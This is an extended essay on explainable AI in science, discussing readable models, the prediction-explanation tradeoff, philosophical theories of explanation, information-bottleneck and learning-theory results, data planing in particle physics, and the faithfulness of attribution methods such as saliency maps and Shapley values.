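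A model that imitates another model's predictions well can still give the wrong reasons for them. Suppose a program uses people's age and criminal record, but not their race, to predict whether they will be arrested again. Race is correlated with both in the American data Rudin has studied, so a second model could imitate the program fairly well with a rule about race. It would be wrong to conclude from this that the program uses race. Rudin thinks journalists at ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. Saliency maps have a different problem. In one of her examples, the map of evidence that a photograph shows a Siberian husky looks essentially the same as the map of evidence that it shows a flute. She would rather call these outputs "summaries of predictions" or "trends" than explanations.

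Rudin's alternative is to train a model that people can read in the first place. One way is to have the algorithm minimise

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (size of the model)

With λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. It produced three rules from records in Broward County, Florida. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. The rules are about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

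A judge can see exactly what these rules do, but the rules don't explain why young men get arrested. Young men may commit more crimes, or the police may watch them more closely. So by Rudin's own distinction, a readable model is still an account of a model. It answers the computation and content questions but leaves the world question open, much as the Rydberg formula did.

Readable models can still help indirectly. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results helped the team far more, because it let them correct problems in the data and discover that some of their assumptions about where the data came from were false.

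### Good predictors that explain badly

A perfectly readable model can still misrepresent the phenomenon. *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy* (Del Giudice, 2024) describes a mistake in which researchers tune a model for prediction, then use it to explain something without considering the tradeoff between the two aims. Del Giudice thinks this mistake has become ubiquitous in scientific uses of machine learning.

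One reason this goes wrong is that a deliberately distorted model often predicts better. Statisticians divide the expected squared error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the estimates are off on average, and variance is how much they vary from one sample to another. Suppose that the true effect is 1, and that estimates from small samples average 1 with a variance of 4. The mean squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance, is 0 + 4 = 4. If we halve every estimate, the average falls to 0.5, so the squared bias rises to 0.25, but the variance falls to 1 and the error is only 1.25. The halved estimates predict much better, but they are systematically wrong about the size of the effect. Popular techniques shrink estimates in this way and often set many of them to exactly zero, whether or not the real effects are zero.

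Very large networks can avoid this trade-off and have little bias, but they are too complicated to interpret. Del Giudice is less sceptical here than Boge, since he allows that such networks may represent the phenomenon's structure in a convoluted form. But he adds that XAI methods typically try to explain the network's behaviour, not the phenomenon.

His other reason is that many models can predict about equally well yet suggest conflicting explanations. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect. In one comparison of 179 classifiers on 121 datasets, dozens performed about equally well on most datasets.

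Research on sex differences in the brain shows how explaining a model can mislead people about the world. Luo and colleagues trained a classifier that could tell men from women by the shape of their cortex with 97% accuracy. They concluded from its weights that the main differences lie in the frontal and limbic lobes. But the classifier's design favoured few features, so it would probably have picked out a few regions even if the differences were spread across the whole cortex.

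Sanchis-Segura and colleagues made the opposite inference. They trained five classifiers on the same brain volumes, with accuracies of 86% to 90%, and used surrogate models to work out which regions each one relied on. The regions varied greatly, which the researchers took as evidence against distinct male and female types of brain. Del Giudice replies that equally good predictors often rely on different features, so these differences are weak evidence about whether the phenomenon is robust. The researchers had also tuned the surrogates for prediction, so some of the differences may have come from the surrogates. They later acknowledged the problem and partly revised their approach.

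Rudin finds the Rashomon effect encouraging. She argues that if very many accurate models exist, at least one is probably readable. She and Del Giudice could both be right. That would be a problem for anyone who wants to explain the world with a readable model, because the model would be one of many that fit the data, and being easy to read is no evidence that it is the true one.

Del Giudice suggests examining a set of good models to see how much each variable matters across them. This helps, but a variable can look important in all of them merely because researchers measured it more precisely than the others. He thinks only explicit causal reasoning guards against such errors, and no measure of a variable's importance supplies that reasoning.

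### Do theories of scientific explanation apply to networks?

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2021) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that XAI can use any of four detailed philosophical theories of scientific explanation. They defend what they call the indefeasibility thesis, which holds that adding complexity to an explanation may make it worse but doesn't stop it from being an explanation.

In Carl Hempel's theory, the oldest of the four, scientists explain an event by deducing it from general laws and particular facts. Erasmus and his co-authors treat a network's weights and architecture as the laws, and the numbers in the input as the facts. In the exclusive-or network, for instance, the nine parameters and the input (1, 1) entail an output of 0. The output of a network with a billion weights can be deduced in the same way, though the deduction is much longer.

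In *Axe the X in XAI*, the philosopher Andrés Páez argues that this thesis is trivial if "explanation" means whatever produced the output, known or unknown, and false if the word means a true description that somebody can give.

Páez's best argument is that a list of weights is not a law, because Hempel required laws to be general and the weights describe one artefact trained on one dataset. He also argues that nobody can verify which weights a network is using, since many different settings would perform equally well. This is much less convincing, because it shows only that people can't infer the weights from the network's performance, and the engineers can read them directly from a file.

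Páez thinks the other three theories do no better. Hempel also had a statistical version, in which laws make the event highly probable. But the fact that a classifier nearly always recognises cats shows only that it is reliable, and doesn't explain why it labelled this photograph a cat. The remaining two theories are about physical causes and mechanisms. A network's units pass numbers to one another, not energy or momentum, so he regards talk of neurons and signals as an analogy. The computer's circuits do carry energy, but he sees no way to match what happens in them to the steps of the calculation.

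Páez seems right that a list of a billion weights is not the kind of explanation people want. But for scientists, it matters more that he and his opponents are arguing about the network's outputs. He distinguishes the causes of a prediction from the causes of a real phenomenon and says he is concerned only with the former. So even if Erasmus and his co-authors were right on every point, a doctor could explain why the network called a mole malignant without knowing why the mole was malignant.

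Páez proposes speaking of "understandable AI" instead of "explainable AI". On his account, someone understands a system if they can use what they know about it, for instance to predict what it would do with a different input or to fix it. A surrogate model only has to be true enough for this purpose, not strictly true.

An advantage of this proposal is that researchers can test it on people, though some of the results Páez cites are discouraging. In one experiment, saliency maps barely helped people predict how a network would classify new images. In another, people who saw the rules behind a program's advice got better at identifying the decisive factor, but no better at predicting the advice in new situations. Páez asks for more when the users are scientists, who need a detailed map of causal relationships based on solid background knowledge. A surrogate model can't provide that by itself.

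### Rationalisations and idealisations

A person who acts on impulse and makes up a respectable reason afterwards is rationalising. Some critics think that XAI does the same for networks. Babic and colleagues call its explanations "fool's gold" that leaves people with "ersatz understanding". Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, turns the complaint into an argument:

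1. The explaining model computes a different function from the black box.
2. It is an imperfect guide to what the black box will do.
3. A model with both of these defects probably doesn't provide a significant degree of understanding.

Fleisher accepts the first two premises but denies the third, because scientists often learn from defective models. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they didn't interact, yet students who learn it understand gases better. Biologists use a model with an infinite, asexually reproducing population to explain why vampire bats feed hungry neighbours. No real bat population is like that, but the model helps show how a habit of returning favours could evolve.

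According to Fleisher, LIME's simple formulas are useful in the same ways. People can follow them. They give some features a weight of zero, which marks those features as unimportant, and they mainly describe the effects of small changes to the input, which are often the changes that people care about. Someone who has been refused a loan, for example, would rather know the effect of a slightly higher salary than the effect of completely different circumstances.

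This is a good answer to the claim that post-hoc explanations can never inform anyone, but a particular explanation may not, as the exclusive-or network shows. For the input (1, 1) and its two nearest neighbours, (0, 1) and (1, 0), the linear formula 2 − x₁ − x₂ fits the network's outputs, so raising x₁ or x₂ seems to lower the output. Around (0, 0), the formula is x₁ + x₂, so raising either variable seems to raise the output. If all four inputs get equal weight, the best linear formula is the constant 0.5, which makes both variables look irrelevant.

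The two local formulas are reasonable idealisations for someone who knows how far they extend. The constant is a mistake, because it marks the only two things that matter as unimportant. Physicists know roughly when the ideal gas law breaks down, but LIME users often don't know when their formula does. Fleisher admits that XAI methods often disagree, and says people should judge them by the same standards as other scientific models. Judging them is in one respect easier than judging models in physics, since researchers can run the network on as many new inputs as they like.

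Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, reach a similar conclusion on practical grounds. They argue that post-hoc explanations can improve doctors' understanding of how a system behaves and make teams of doctors and AI more accurate, even when the explanations don't copy the system's reasoning.

None of this yet shows that XAI can help us understand the world. The gas law is a model of gases, whereas LIME's formula is a model of a network, as Fleisher says himself. One of his examples is a classifier that seemed good at telling wolves from huskies. LIME showed that it was relying on snow in the background. This was true and useful to know, but it taught nobody anything about wolves. To learn about wolves this way, we would need the network to be a good model of wolves and LIME's formula to be a good model of the network. Fleisher's argument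 defends only the second condition.

The sceptics are right about the world question, but they go too far if they say that scientists can learn nothing about the world from XAI. Suppose that the classifier had worked on photographs from everywhere, and an accurate XAI method had shown that it relied on leg length. Zoologists would then have learned a fact about the animals, that leg length distinguishes wolves from huskies, though not why wolves have longer legs. Boge and Mosig's broad sense of "XAI" covers cases like this. Räz and Beisbart accept something similar in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning*, where they call it plausible that networks can be fruitful heuristics for finding new candidate explanations.

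### Building explanation into training

Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) start from the premise that better methods of reading a trained network won't help if it contains no explanation. In *From Observation to Insight*, they write that interpretability research is about interpreting the model and not the world. They cite mixed results from networks trained on proteins, cells and planetary orbits, and conclude that predictive training often fails to produce mechanisms. They therefore want to build the search for mechanisms into training.

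They call the systems they have in mind Mechanistic World Models. A world model is a network that predicts how its surroundings will change. The mechanistic kind would have four components:

- types, which are the roles that a quantity can play, such as position or mass
- variables, which are the particular quantities in a system, each with a type
- mechanisms, which are rules that turn quantities of some types into quantities of others
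- bindings, which specify which variables fill which roles

For example, a system that had learned the motion of the planets might contain a mechanism for gravity that computes accelerations from masses and positions. To predict the motion of Jupiter's moons, it would apply the same mechanism to them. An ordinary network might have to learn the moons' orbits from scratch.

During training, the system would minimise the sum of three quantities over many different environments:

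L_pred + Ω_p + Ω_c

L_pred is the error of the system's predictions. Ω_p penalises complicated variables and mechanisms, and Ω_c penalises failure to reuse mechanisms across environments. Posner and colleagues also want the system to propose new combinations of mechanisms and choose experiments that would distinguish between rival explanations.

The proposal has no experimental results so far, and Posner and colleagues say that no existing system realises it in full. They compare ten methods that each realise part of it. Three of these discover their own variables and five learn mechanisms, but none does both. COMET, the closest to what they want, keeps a library of mechanisms and reuses them in new environments, but it handles only interactions between pairs of objects and doesn't yet scale. Posner and colleagues also concede that predictive networks might acquire some of these properties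 just by getting bigger.

A system like this would give scientists much more than a ranking of features, because it would propose a mechanism whose implications they could work out. But the penalty on complexity is a bias of the kind Del Giudice warns about. It helps scientists find the truth if the phenomenon consists of a few reusable parts, but misleads them otherwise, and many things in biology may not be so tidy. The mechanisms would be hypotheses, which scientists would have to test as they would an idea from a heatmap.

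### When nobody knows the right variables

Rudin's advice works best when the data come with meaningful features, such as age and prior offences. She reports that simple models then often do as well as complicated ones. Building these simple models can take a lot of computing and expertise, but the effort seems justified when a mistake could keep somebody in prison.

Her advice is harder to follow when the data are pixels, because a short rule about a few pixels wouldn't mean anything. For images, she and her colleagues have built networks that compare parts of a new picture with typical parts of the training pictures, such as the head or feathers of a blue jay. These networks were roughly as accurate as the black boxes they came from. People can see whether such a comparison makes sense because they already know what a bird's head is, but a physicist looking at part of a collision may have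 no similar knowledge to rely on.

Rudin responds to the objection that black boxes find hidden patterns by arguing that a readable model might find the same patterns if its designer made it flexible enough. But the designer would have to know what sort of pattern to allow for, and in exploratory research perhaps nobody does. If the physicists in the collider study had used only their seven variables, they would have missed whatever else the deep network found in the raw measurements. Some phenomena may also be too complicated for any readable model. Yarkoni and Westfall (2017), in *Choosing Prediction Over Explanation in Psychology*, warn that the things psychologists study may not be simple enough for models that people can comprehend.

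Mechanistic World Models are supposed to find the variables themselves, which would make them ideal for such cases if they worked. But infinitely many sets of variables fit the same observations equally well, so no method can find the right set without further assumptions. Assumptions about causes can narrow the choice, but Posner and colleagues say that the successes so far come largely from synthetic tests. Programs that search for equations have mostly rediscovered known laws, and they need somebody to supply the variables. A scientist who builds structure into a network is therefore relying on an assumption about the phenomenon, and may have little evidence for it when the field is new.

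Post-hoc XAI has the advantage that it requires no such bet, and scientists can apply it to whichever network predicts best. But an attribution method scores only the inputs it receives, such as pixels or momenta. Someone still has to think of the quantity that those inputs combine to form.

Rudin does see one use for black boxes in research, which is to show how accurate a model could be. The deep network's better score with the raw collider measurements showed this without any XAI. Physicists could test a proposed eighth variable by adding it to the other seven and seeing whether the gap got smaller, but they would still have to come up with the variable themselves.

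## Does explaining how a network learns reveal what it learned?

Boge claims that reducing how-opacity (not knowing how a network learns) will not necessarily reduce what-opacity (not knowing what it has learned). Even if physicists knew exactly how training turns data into weights, they might still be unable to work out what a deep network will find in their collisions, and might still have to guess at an eighth variable. Boge treats two aspects of a process's opacity as independent if researchers can address them with separate sets of variables that refer to different features of the process.

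For a network, one set of variables describes the method and includes the weights, the biases and the activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies. The other set describes the task and might include a particle's mass or a protein's substructures. Boge accepts that many XAI studies use both sets, but he needs only one study of each kind to satisfy the criterion, and he offers both.

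### Measuring what each layer keeps

For the method, Boge cites Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, who tracked how a network's layers change during training. They measured this with mutual information, which is the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y))] = H(X) − H(X|Y)

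Here p(x,y) is the probability that X = x and Y = y. H(X) is the entropy of X, the uncertainty about it in bits, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Suppose half of the moles a hospital examines are malignant, so the diagnosis has an entropy of one bit. If 90% of malignant moles and only 10% of benign ones have ragged borders, knowing whether a mole's border is ragged gives 0.53 bits of information about the diagnosis. A sign equally common in both groups would give none.

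Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby gave each layer T two coordinates: I(X;T), the information it preserves about the input, and I(T;Y), the information it preserves about the right answer. Each input was 12 numbers, each 0 or 1, representing 12 points spread over a sphere, and the right answers followed a rule that didn't depend on the sphere's rotation. The networks had up to seven hidden layers, which narrowed from 12 units to 2, and used the activation function tanh, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. To calculate the information, the researchers sorted each unit's output into 30 equal intervals. They repeated everything with 50 sets of random starting weights.

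During the first few hundred passes through the training data, the layers gained information about the answers. Over the thousands of passes that followed, they lost information about the inputs. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called these phases fitting and compression. They thought compression came from the randomness of training on small batches and largely explained why deep networks succeed on new examples.

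Boge points out that what the inputs stood for made no difference to this study. The two coordinates, I(X;T) and I(T;Y), could not have revealed what they stood for. Suppose that the ruler beside a mole is exactly as good a sign of malignancy as the ragged border. A layer that records only the border has I(X;T) = 1 and I(T;Y) = 0.53, and so does a layer that records only the ruler, so both layers would be at the same point on a plot of the two coordinates. This example supports Boge better than his own remark does, because it shows that someone could follow both coordinates perfectly through training and still not know whether the network had learned to detect rulers.

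### The compression that came from the measurement

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, repeated the experiment with the original code and then replaced tanh with max(0, x), which engineers use more often. The compression phase disappeared, and information about the input rose throughout training in every layer that used the new function. The researchers saw the same contrast in larger networks trained on handwritten digits.

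They traced the difference to the 30 intervals. If a network adds no noise, the mutual information between a continuous input and a unit's exact output is generally infinite, so researchers have to sort the outputs into intervals to get a finite number. Weights tend to grow during training, and large weights push a tanh unit's output towards −1 or 1, so eventually nearly all the outputs fall into the two outermost intervals. The unit then seems to carry about one bit, however much it carried earlier. The function max(0, x) has no upper limit, so larger weights spread out its positive outputs instead.

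Saxe and colleagues also found compression when every training step used the whole dataset, which removes the randomness that was supposed to cause it. Some of their networks did well on new examples without compressing, and others compressed but did badly. The dispute was still going in 2022. That year, *Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference* again reported both phases and noted that the original researchers rejected their critics' way of estimating mutual information, and Schwartz-Ziv restated the two-phase claim in *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*. But by then the claim that compression is a general feature of training had lost most of its support.

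Boge knew about the rebuttal and thought it made no difference to his argument. He is right that a question can be separate even if an answer to it is wrong. But he also said that the study contributed to understanding how certain networks learn, and a result that depends so heavily on how researchers sorted the outputs doesn't contribute much. Later work on optimisation offers better examples for his argument.

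### Removing one variable at a time

Boge's other study is about content. Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek (2017), in *What is the Machine Learning?*, used a method they called data planing, after the carpenter's tool. They chose a physical variable m, such as mass, and gave each simulated collision the weight

w = 1 / (C p(m))

where p(m) is how common that value of m is among collisions of the same kind, and C is a constant. If ten times as many signal collisions have a mass near 1,000 as near 700, each of those near 1,000 counts a tenth as much. After weighting, both signal and background are spread evenly over all masses, so mass no longer helps to tell them apart. The researchers then trained new networks on the weighted collisions and saw how far the scores fell.

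The signal was a hypothetical heavy particle, the Z′, which decays into an electron and a positron. In the background collisions a photon produced the same pair. The networks received the energy and momentum of the electron and the positron. Chang and colleagues considered two versions of the Z′. One couples equally to left-handed and right-handed particles, as the photon does, so theory says that only the mass of the pair can distinguish it from the background. The other couples only to left-handed particles, which also affects the directions in which the electron and positron fly off. Physicists can describe this with rapidity,

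y = ½ log[(E + p_z) / (E − p_z)]

where E is a particle's energy and p_z its momentum along the beam. With the left-handed Z′, the electron's rapidity is usually larger in size than the positron's.

The scores in *What is the Machine Learning?* are areas under the ROC curve, so a score of 0.5 is no better than random guessing. The linear networks had no hidden layers and the deep ones had three.

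| Training data | Equal coupling: linear | Equal coupling: deep | Left-handed only: linear | Left-handed only: deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momenta, with mass as an extra input | 0.939 | 0.989 | 0.942 | 0.990 |
| Momenta, mass planed away | 0.506 | 0.494 | 0.627 | 0.626 |
| Momenta, mass and rapidity difference planed away | – | – | 0.524 | 0.532 |

With equal coupling, planing away the mass reduced both networks to guessing, but with left-handed coupling they still did slightly better than chance until Chang and colleagues also removed the difference in rapidity. The researchers didn't need to know how the weights changed during training to learn this. They cite Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby for work on the "related question of how the machine learns".

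However, planing tests new networks instead of the one that scientists started with. This hardly matters for equal coupling. Once the mass was gone, no network could find any useful information, so a network that scored 0.989 on the original collisions must have been using information about mass in some form. The left-handed case is less clear. A score of 0.626 shows that the data contained other useful information and that a new network could use it. The original network may have barely used it, because there was little left to gain with the mass available, since the best deep scores for the two versions of the Z′ differ by only 0.001.

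### Separate questions may have related answers

Boge's criterion shows that researchers can investigate two things separately, but not that learning one tells them nothing about the other. A doctor can measure a patient's height and weight separately, for example, so the two would pass a test like Boge's. Yet someone who knows that a patient is two metres tall can make a much better guess at the patient's weight.

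The example of the border and the ruler is enough to support Boge's "not necessarily", and he notes in a footnote that reducing how-opacity is sometimes a useful first step towards reducing what-opacity. But his worry that scientists may end up with discoveries they can't make sense of requires that, in those cases, no account of how the network learned can reveal what it found. Two studies that address one question each can't establish this stronger claim.

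The studies suggest that the two kinds of explanation are more closely connected. Planing rests on the assumption that the original network was deep enough, and trained enough, to use nearly all the information in the data, which is a claim about how training went. Chang and colleagues checked this by adding the mass as an extra input and confirming that the deep network's score hardly changed. They also compared linear and deep networks to see whether the useful information was a simple weighted sum of the inputs or something more complicated. Depth is part of the method, so they used variables from both of Boge's sets, although they could have planed away the mass without this comparison.

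Saxe and colleagues also found out something about what their network learned. In one experiment, 30 inputs affected the right answer and another 70 were pure noise. The layer's information about all 100 inputs together kept rising. But when the researchers measured the two groups separately, information about the useful inputs went up, while information about the noise rose at first and then fell. They had used a statistic meant for studying training to find out what the network was learning to ignore. A researcher could tell the border detector from the ruler detector in the same way, by measuring each layer's information about borders and about rulers, but would have to think of rulers first. Saxe and colleagues already knew which inputs were noise because they had made the data.

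### Räz and statistical relevance

If Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby had been right, their theory of training would also have said something about content. They thought that trained layers come close to minimising

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

where β sets how much the information about the answer is worth. This is the information bottleneck. In the ideal case, a layer keeps everything in the input that bears on the answer and discards the rest. Statisticians call such a summary a minimal sufficient statistic.

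Tim Räz has proved that minimal sufficient statistics are equivalent to a central notion in the philosopher Wesley Salmon's theory of explanation. According to Salmon, we explain why a mole is malignant by sorting moles into classes, using every factor that changes the probability of malignancy and no others. Räz argues that this idea of statistical relevance can help us understand deep networks, though he accepts that the resulting explanations don't give causes.

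They can fall far short. In the example of the border and the ruler, suppose the two signs occur independently among malignant moles, and also among benign ones. The probability that a mole with both signs is malignant is then 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.99. It is about 0.01 with neither sign and 0.5 with only one, whichever sign it is. So Salmon's method puts moles with only a ragged border in the same class as moles with only a ruler. An ideally compressed layer would encode how many signs were present but not which ones. It would predict as well as the two signs allow, but it would no longer distinguish a symptom from a doctor's habit.

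Even a proof that training always ends in such a layer would therefore not answer the world question, and it would answer the content question only for someone who already knew how the inputs and answers were related. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby could say that their 4,096 possible inputs fell into 64 classes because they had chosen the rule, which scientists with new data are usually trying to find. Saxe and colleagues also found that many networks don't compress in this way, so scientists can't assume that theirs has.

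### What current theories of training can predict

Research on training has since advanced. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a theory is emerging and propose to call it learning mechanics. They cite simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly, the behaviour of infinitely large networks, simple empirical laws, progress in understanding the settings that engineers choose before training, and patterns that recur in very different networks.

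Some of these results are only about training. Consider a loss that depends on one parameter, L = ½λθ², where λ is the curvature. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η turns θ into (1 − ηλ)θ. If λ is greater than 2/η, the factor 1 − ηλ is below −1, so each step takes θ across the minimum and further away from it. When a real network is trained on the whole dataset at every step, the largest curvature of its loss typically rises to about 2/η and stays there, without causing training to fail. Simon and colleagues report that Cohen and colleagues explained this in 2025 by splitting the motion of the weights into rapid oscillations and a smooth average path, called a central flow. The average path behaves as if training also penalised curvature, and its predictions closely match what happens in realistic networks.

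This is a much better example for Boge than the information bottleneck. It answers part of the training question, and its equations contain no variable for mass or ragged borders. The data enter only through the loss. In principle, someone could follow the flow for a given dataset to predict roughly where the weights will end up, but the predicted weights would be no easier to interpret than trained ones.

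Other results do bear on content. A deep linear network is one without activation functions, so that its layers only multiply and add. With suitable data and starting weights, it learns the associations in the data one after another, strongest first. In the simplest two-layer case, the strength a that the network has given to an association follows

da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where s is the association's strength in the data and t is training time in suitable units. Suppose that one association has s = 4, another has s = 1, and both start at a = 0.01. The network is halfway to learning the strong one at t = 0.75 and halfway to learning the weak one at t = 2.3. If engineers stop at t = 1.5, it will have learned more than 99% of the strong association but only about 17% of the weak one.

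Here a theory of training, together with the data, predicts what a network has learned by a given moment, so answering the training question clearly helps answer the content question. But the associations and their strengths come from the data, and a statistician could calculate them without any network. The theory adds the order in which the network learns them. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones, but no equally general calculation exists for these networks.

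How a network is trained can also determine whether it is worth looking inside. In an experiment that Simon and colleagues reproduce, a network with 200 hidden units learned to imitate a "teacher" network with three. When the researchers multiplied the learner's output by a small number, its weights changed a lot and clustered around the three directions that the teacher used, so someone who inspected them would see the structure behind the data. When they multiplied it by a large number, the loss still fell but the weights hardly moved, so inspecting them would reveal mostly the random numbers they started with.

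Simon and colleagues also describe a formula called the neural feature ansatz, which says that after training

W₁ᵀW₁ ∝ average of (∇f)(∇f)ᵀ

W₁ holds the first layer's weights, and ∇f is the sensitivity of the network's output to each input. Roughly, the first layer amplifies the combinations of inputs that most affect the output. The formula is inexact but often very accurate, and theorists can only partly explain why it holds. With a full explanation, they would know why a network's first layer forms the features it does. Even then, the formula would not predict a discovery, because its right-hand side contains f, the trained network's function. It relates the weights to what the network learned only after training has produced both.

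Networks with different architectures, and even networks trained on different kinds of data, often develop similar internal representations, and the similarity increases as networks get larger and perform better. This is the most hopeful evidence for science. Simon and colleagues suggest that the similarity may reflect structure in the data, in which case studying a network would partly be a way of studying what produced the data. They also report that how similar the representations appear depends heavily on how researchers measure them. Similarity also doesn't rule out a shared mistake, since networks trained on the same hospital's photographs might all learn to look for rulers.

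Simon and colleagues describe learning mechanics as "too low-level to answer important questions of semantic meaning on its own". They want mechanistic interpretability researchers to identify features and learning theorists to explain how those features develop. The theorists would also determine whether the usual assumptions about features hold, for example, that a feature corresponds to a direction in a layer's activity. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, is more cautious about what theory has achieved so far. Nguyen writes that although code completely specifies training, predictions about training typically hold only in closely related settings, and most successes come from experiment.

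### When small differences grow

There may also be limits to what any theory of training can predict. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) compare training with complex systems in nature. They distinguish learning opacity, not understanding how the weights evolve, from prediction opacity, not knowing what real-world patterns the trained network encodes. They attribute learning opacity to three properties of training, which are its sensitivity to the starting weights, its sensitivity to the training data, and its feedback. Engineers could not remove these properties without fundamentally changing how networks learn, so Stein and Raidl conclude that some of the opacity may be irreducible.

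A ball on the ridge of a roof may roll down either side, depending on a nudge too small to notice. If training resembles this, two networks with almost the same starting weights could end up relying on different signs of cancer. A theory of training might predict how often networks of this kind become ruler detectors, but a doctor would still have to examine the one in the hospital. Differences in weights may not always change what a network learns, though. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby studied 50 networks that had very different weights but followed similar paths on the plot of the two coordinates. From this study of training, they concluded that interpreting single weights or neurons in such networks can be meaningless, which is a recommendation about where to look for what a network has learned.

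Stein and Raidl think that explaining how networks learn will "most likely" help to explain what they encode, because the trained network is a direct product of learning. This is a reasonable hope, but the argument for it is weak. Søgaard's example of an untrained network with lucky parameters shows that what a network encodes does not depend on how it got its parameters. Knowing how a network learned may make its content easier to find, as it does in linear networks, but the fact that it was trained doesn't guarantee this. Even if some learning opacity is irreducible, we may still be able to find out what a network encodes. Chang and colleagues, for example, found that mass mattered without explaining how any weight got its value.

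### What would settle the matter

Theorists could use the two equally informative signs to test whether a theory of training predicts what a network learns. Given the hospital's photographs, the architecture and the training settings, they would predict how heavily the outputs will depend on the border and how heavily on the ruler before any network is trained. Engineers would then train many networks from different starting weights and test them on new photographs in which the border and the ruler point to opposite diagnoses. Ordinary statistics could not make this prediction, because the two signs carry the same amount of information. A correct prediction would require knowing something about learning, perhaps that networks pick up a straight edge sooner than an irregular outline. The theory would be even more convincing if it also predicted how the dependence shifts when engineers change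 the learning rate but not the photographs.

Success would show that a theory can choose between features that people have already named. Boge worries about features that nobody has named, which would need a harder test. The theory would have to take the raw collider measurements that Baldi and colleagues used and produce the combination of momenta behind the deep network's unexplained advantage over the physicists' seven variables. Nothing Simon and colleagues describe comes close to doing this for a realistic network.

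## Do explanation methods correctly report what a model relies on?

No theory of training can yet tell physicists what a network will find in their collision data, so they have to train one and then examine it. What they learn depends on how faithful the explanation is, meaning how correctly it reports what the network does or relies on. Faithfulness doesn't depend on whether the network is right about the world. If a mole classifier relies on rulers in the photos, a faithful explanation has to include them, even though rulers aren't medical evidence.

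Faithfulness is hard to check because nobody knows independently what the network relies on. "Relies on" is also ambiguous, even for a function of two numbers.

### Four scores for one function

Suppose a network gives each photograph of a mole a suspicion score f(x) = max(x₁, x₂), where x₁ measures how ragged the border is and x₂ measures how visible a ruler is. In one photograph x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2, so the score is 3. Many attribution methods need a baseline b, an input that represents the absence of the features. Here b = (0, 0).

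Gradient saliency is the slope of the output at the photograph itself:

G_j = ∂f/∂x_j

Near (3, 2) the border is the larger input, so f equals x₁ and the scores are (1, 0).

Occlusion resets one feature to its baseline value and records how far the output falls:

O_j = f(x) − f(x with x_j set to b_j)

Removing the ragged border lowers the output from 3 to 2, and removing the ruler leaves it at 3, so occlusion also gives (1, 0). It matches the gradient here only by coincidence. For a photograph at (5, 2), the gradient would still be (1, 0), but occlusion would give (3, 0).

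Integrated gradients use the straight line from the baseline to the photograph:

IG_j = (x_j − b_j) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_j (b + α(x − b)) dα

The border is the larger input all along this line, so it gets 3 × 1 = 3 and the ruler gets 2 × 0 = 0.

With p features, the Shapley average over every order of adding them is

φ_j = Σ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other features, and v(S) is the output when the features in S have their real values and the rest have baseline values. If the border comes first, it adds 3 and the ruler adds nothing. If the ruler comes first, it adds 2 and the border adds 1. The averages are 2 and 1.

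| Method | Border | Ruler | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 | What would a tiny change to this feature do? |
| Occlusion | 1 | 0 | What would happen if this feature alone went back to its baseline? |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 0 | How much does this feature add if all the features grow together from the baseline? |
| Shapley value | 2 | 1 | How much does this feature add on average if the features arrive one at a time? |

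Three methods give the ruler no credit and one gives it a third, but all four results are correct because the methods measure different things. The network can still rely on a ruler despite the zeros, since in a photograph with a smoother border, at (1, 2), the ruler alone would set the score. The Shapley value of 1 doesn't mean that removing the ruler from this photograph would lower its score.

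Occlusion can also miss every sign the model relies on. At (2, 2), removing either sign leaves the output at 2 because the other sign remains, so both signs score 0.

The choice of baseline matters too. With a baseline of (0, 4), which might suit a clinic where every photograph has a prominent ruler, integrated gradients for the original photograph are 0.6 for the border and −1.6 for the ruler. The ruler now seems to be the more important feature, even though the network and the photograph haven't changed. So when methods disagree, scientists have to decide which question they are asking, since taking a vote among the methods won't help.

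### Maps that survive the loss of the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. This is a harsher test than checking whether a map highlights sensible parts of the picture, which is how people often judge them. They took Inception v3, a network that recognises objects in photographs, and replaced its trained weights with random numbers in 17 stages, working down from the layers nearest the output until nothing the network had learned was left. If a map shows what the network learned, it should have changed a great deal by then.

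Maps of the plain gradient changed, and so did those from GradCAM, which builds a coarse map from the last convolutional layer. But Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the layers, produced much the same map throughout. A program that only marks sharp edges in a photograph, without using a network, produced strikingly similar pictures.

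With integrated gradients, the signs of the scores became scrambled almost as soon as the randomisation began, but the outline of the bird in the photograph remained visible. The outline remained because the formula multiplies each slope by x_j − b_j, so with a black baseline every black pixel scores exactly 0 whatever the weights are.

Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a network could only memorise them. The networks reproduced the shuffled labels for more than 95% of the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. The integrated-gradients map for a handwritten zero still looked like a zero. Similarly, a pathologist who recognises the tissue under a heatmap may only be recognising the slide and learning nothing about the network.

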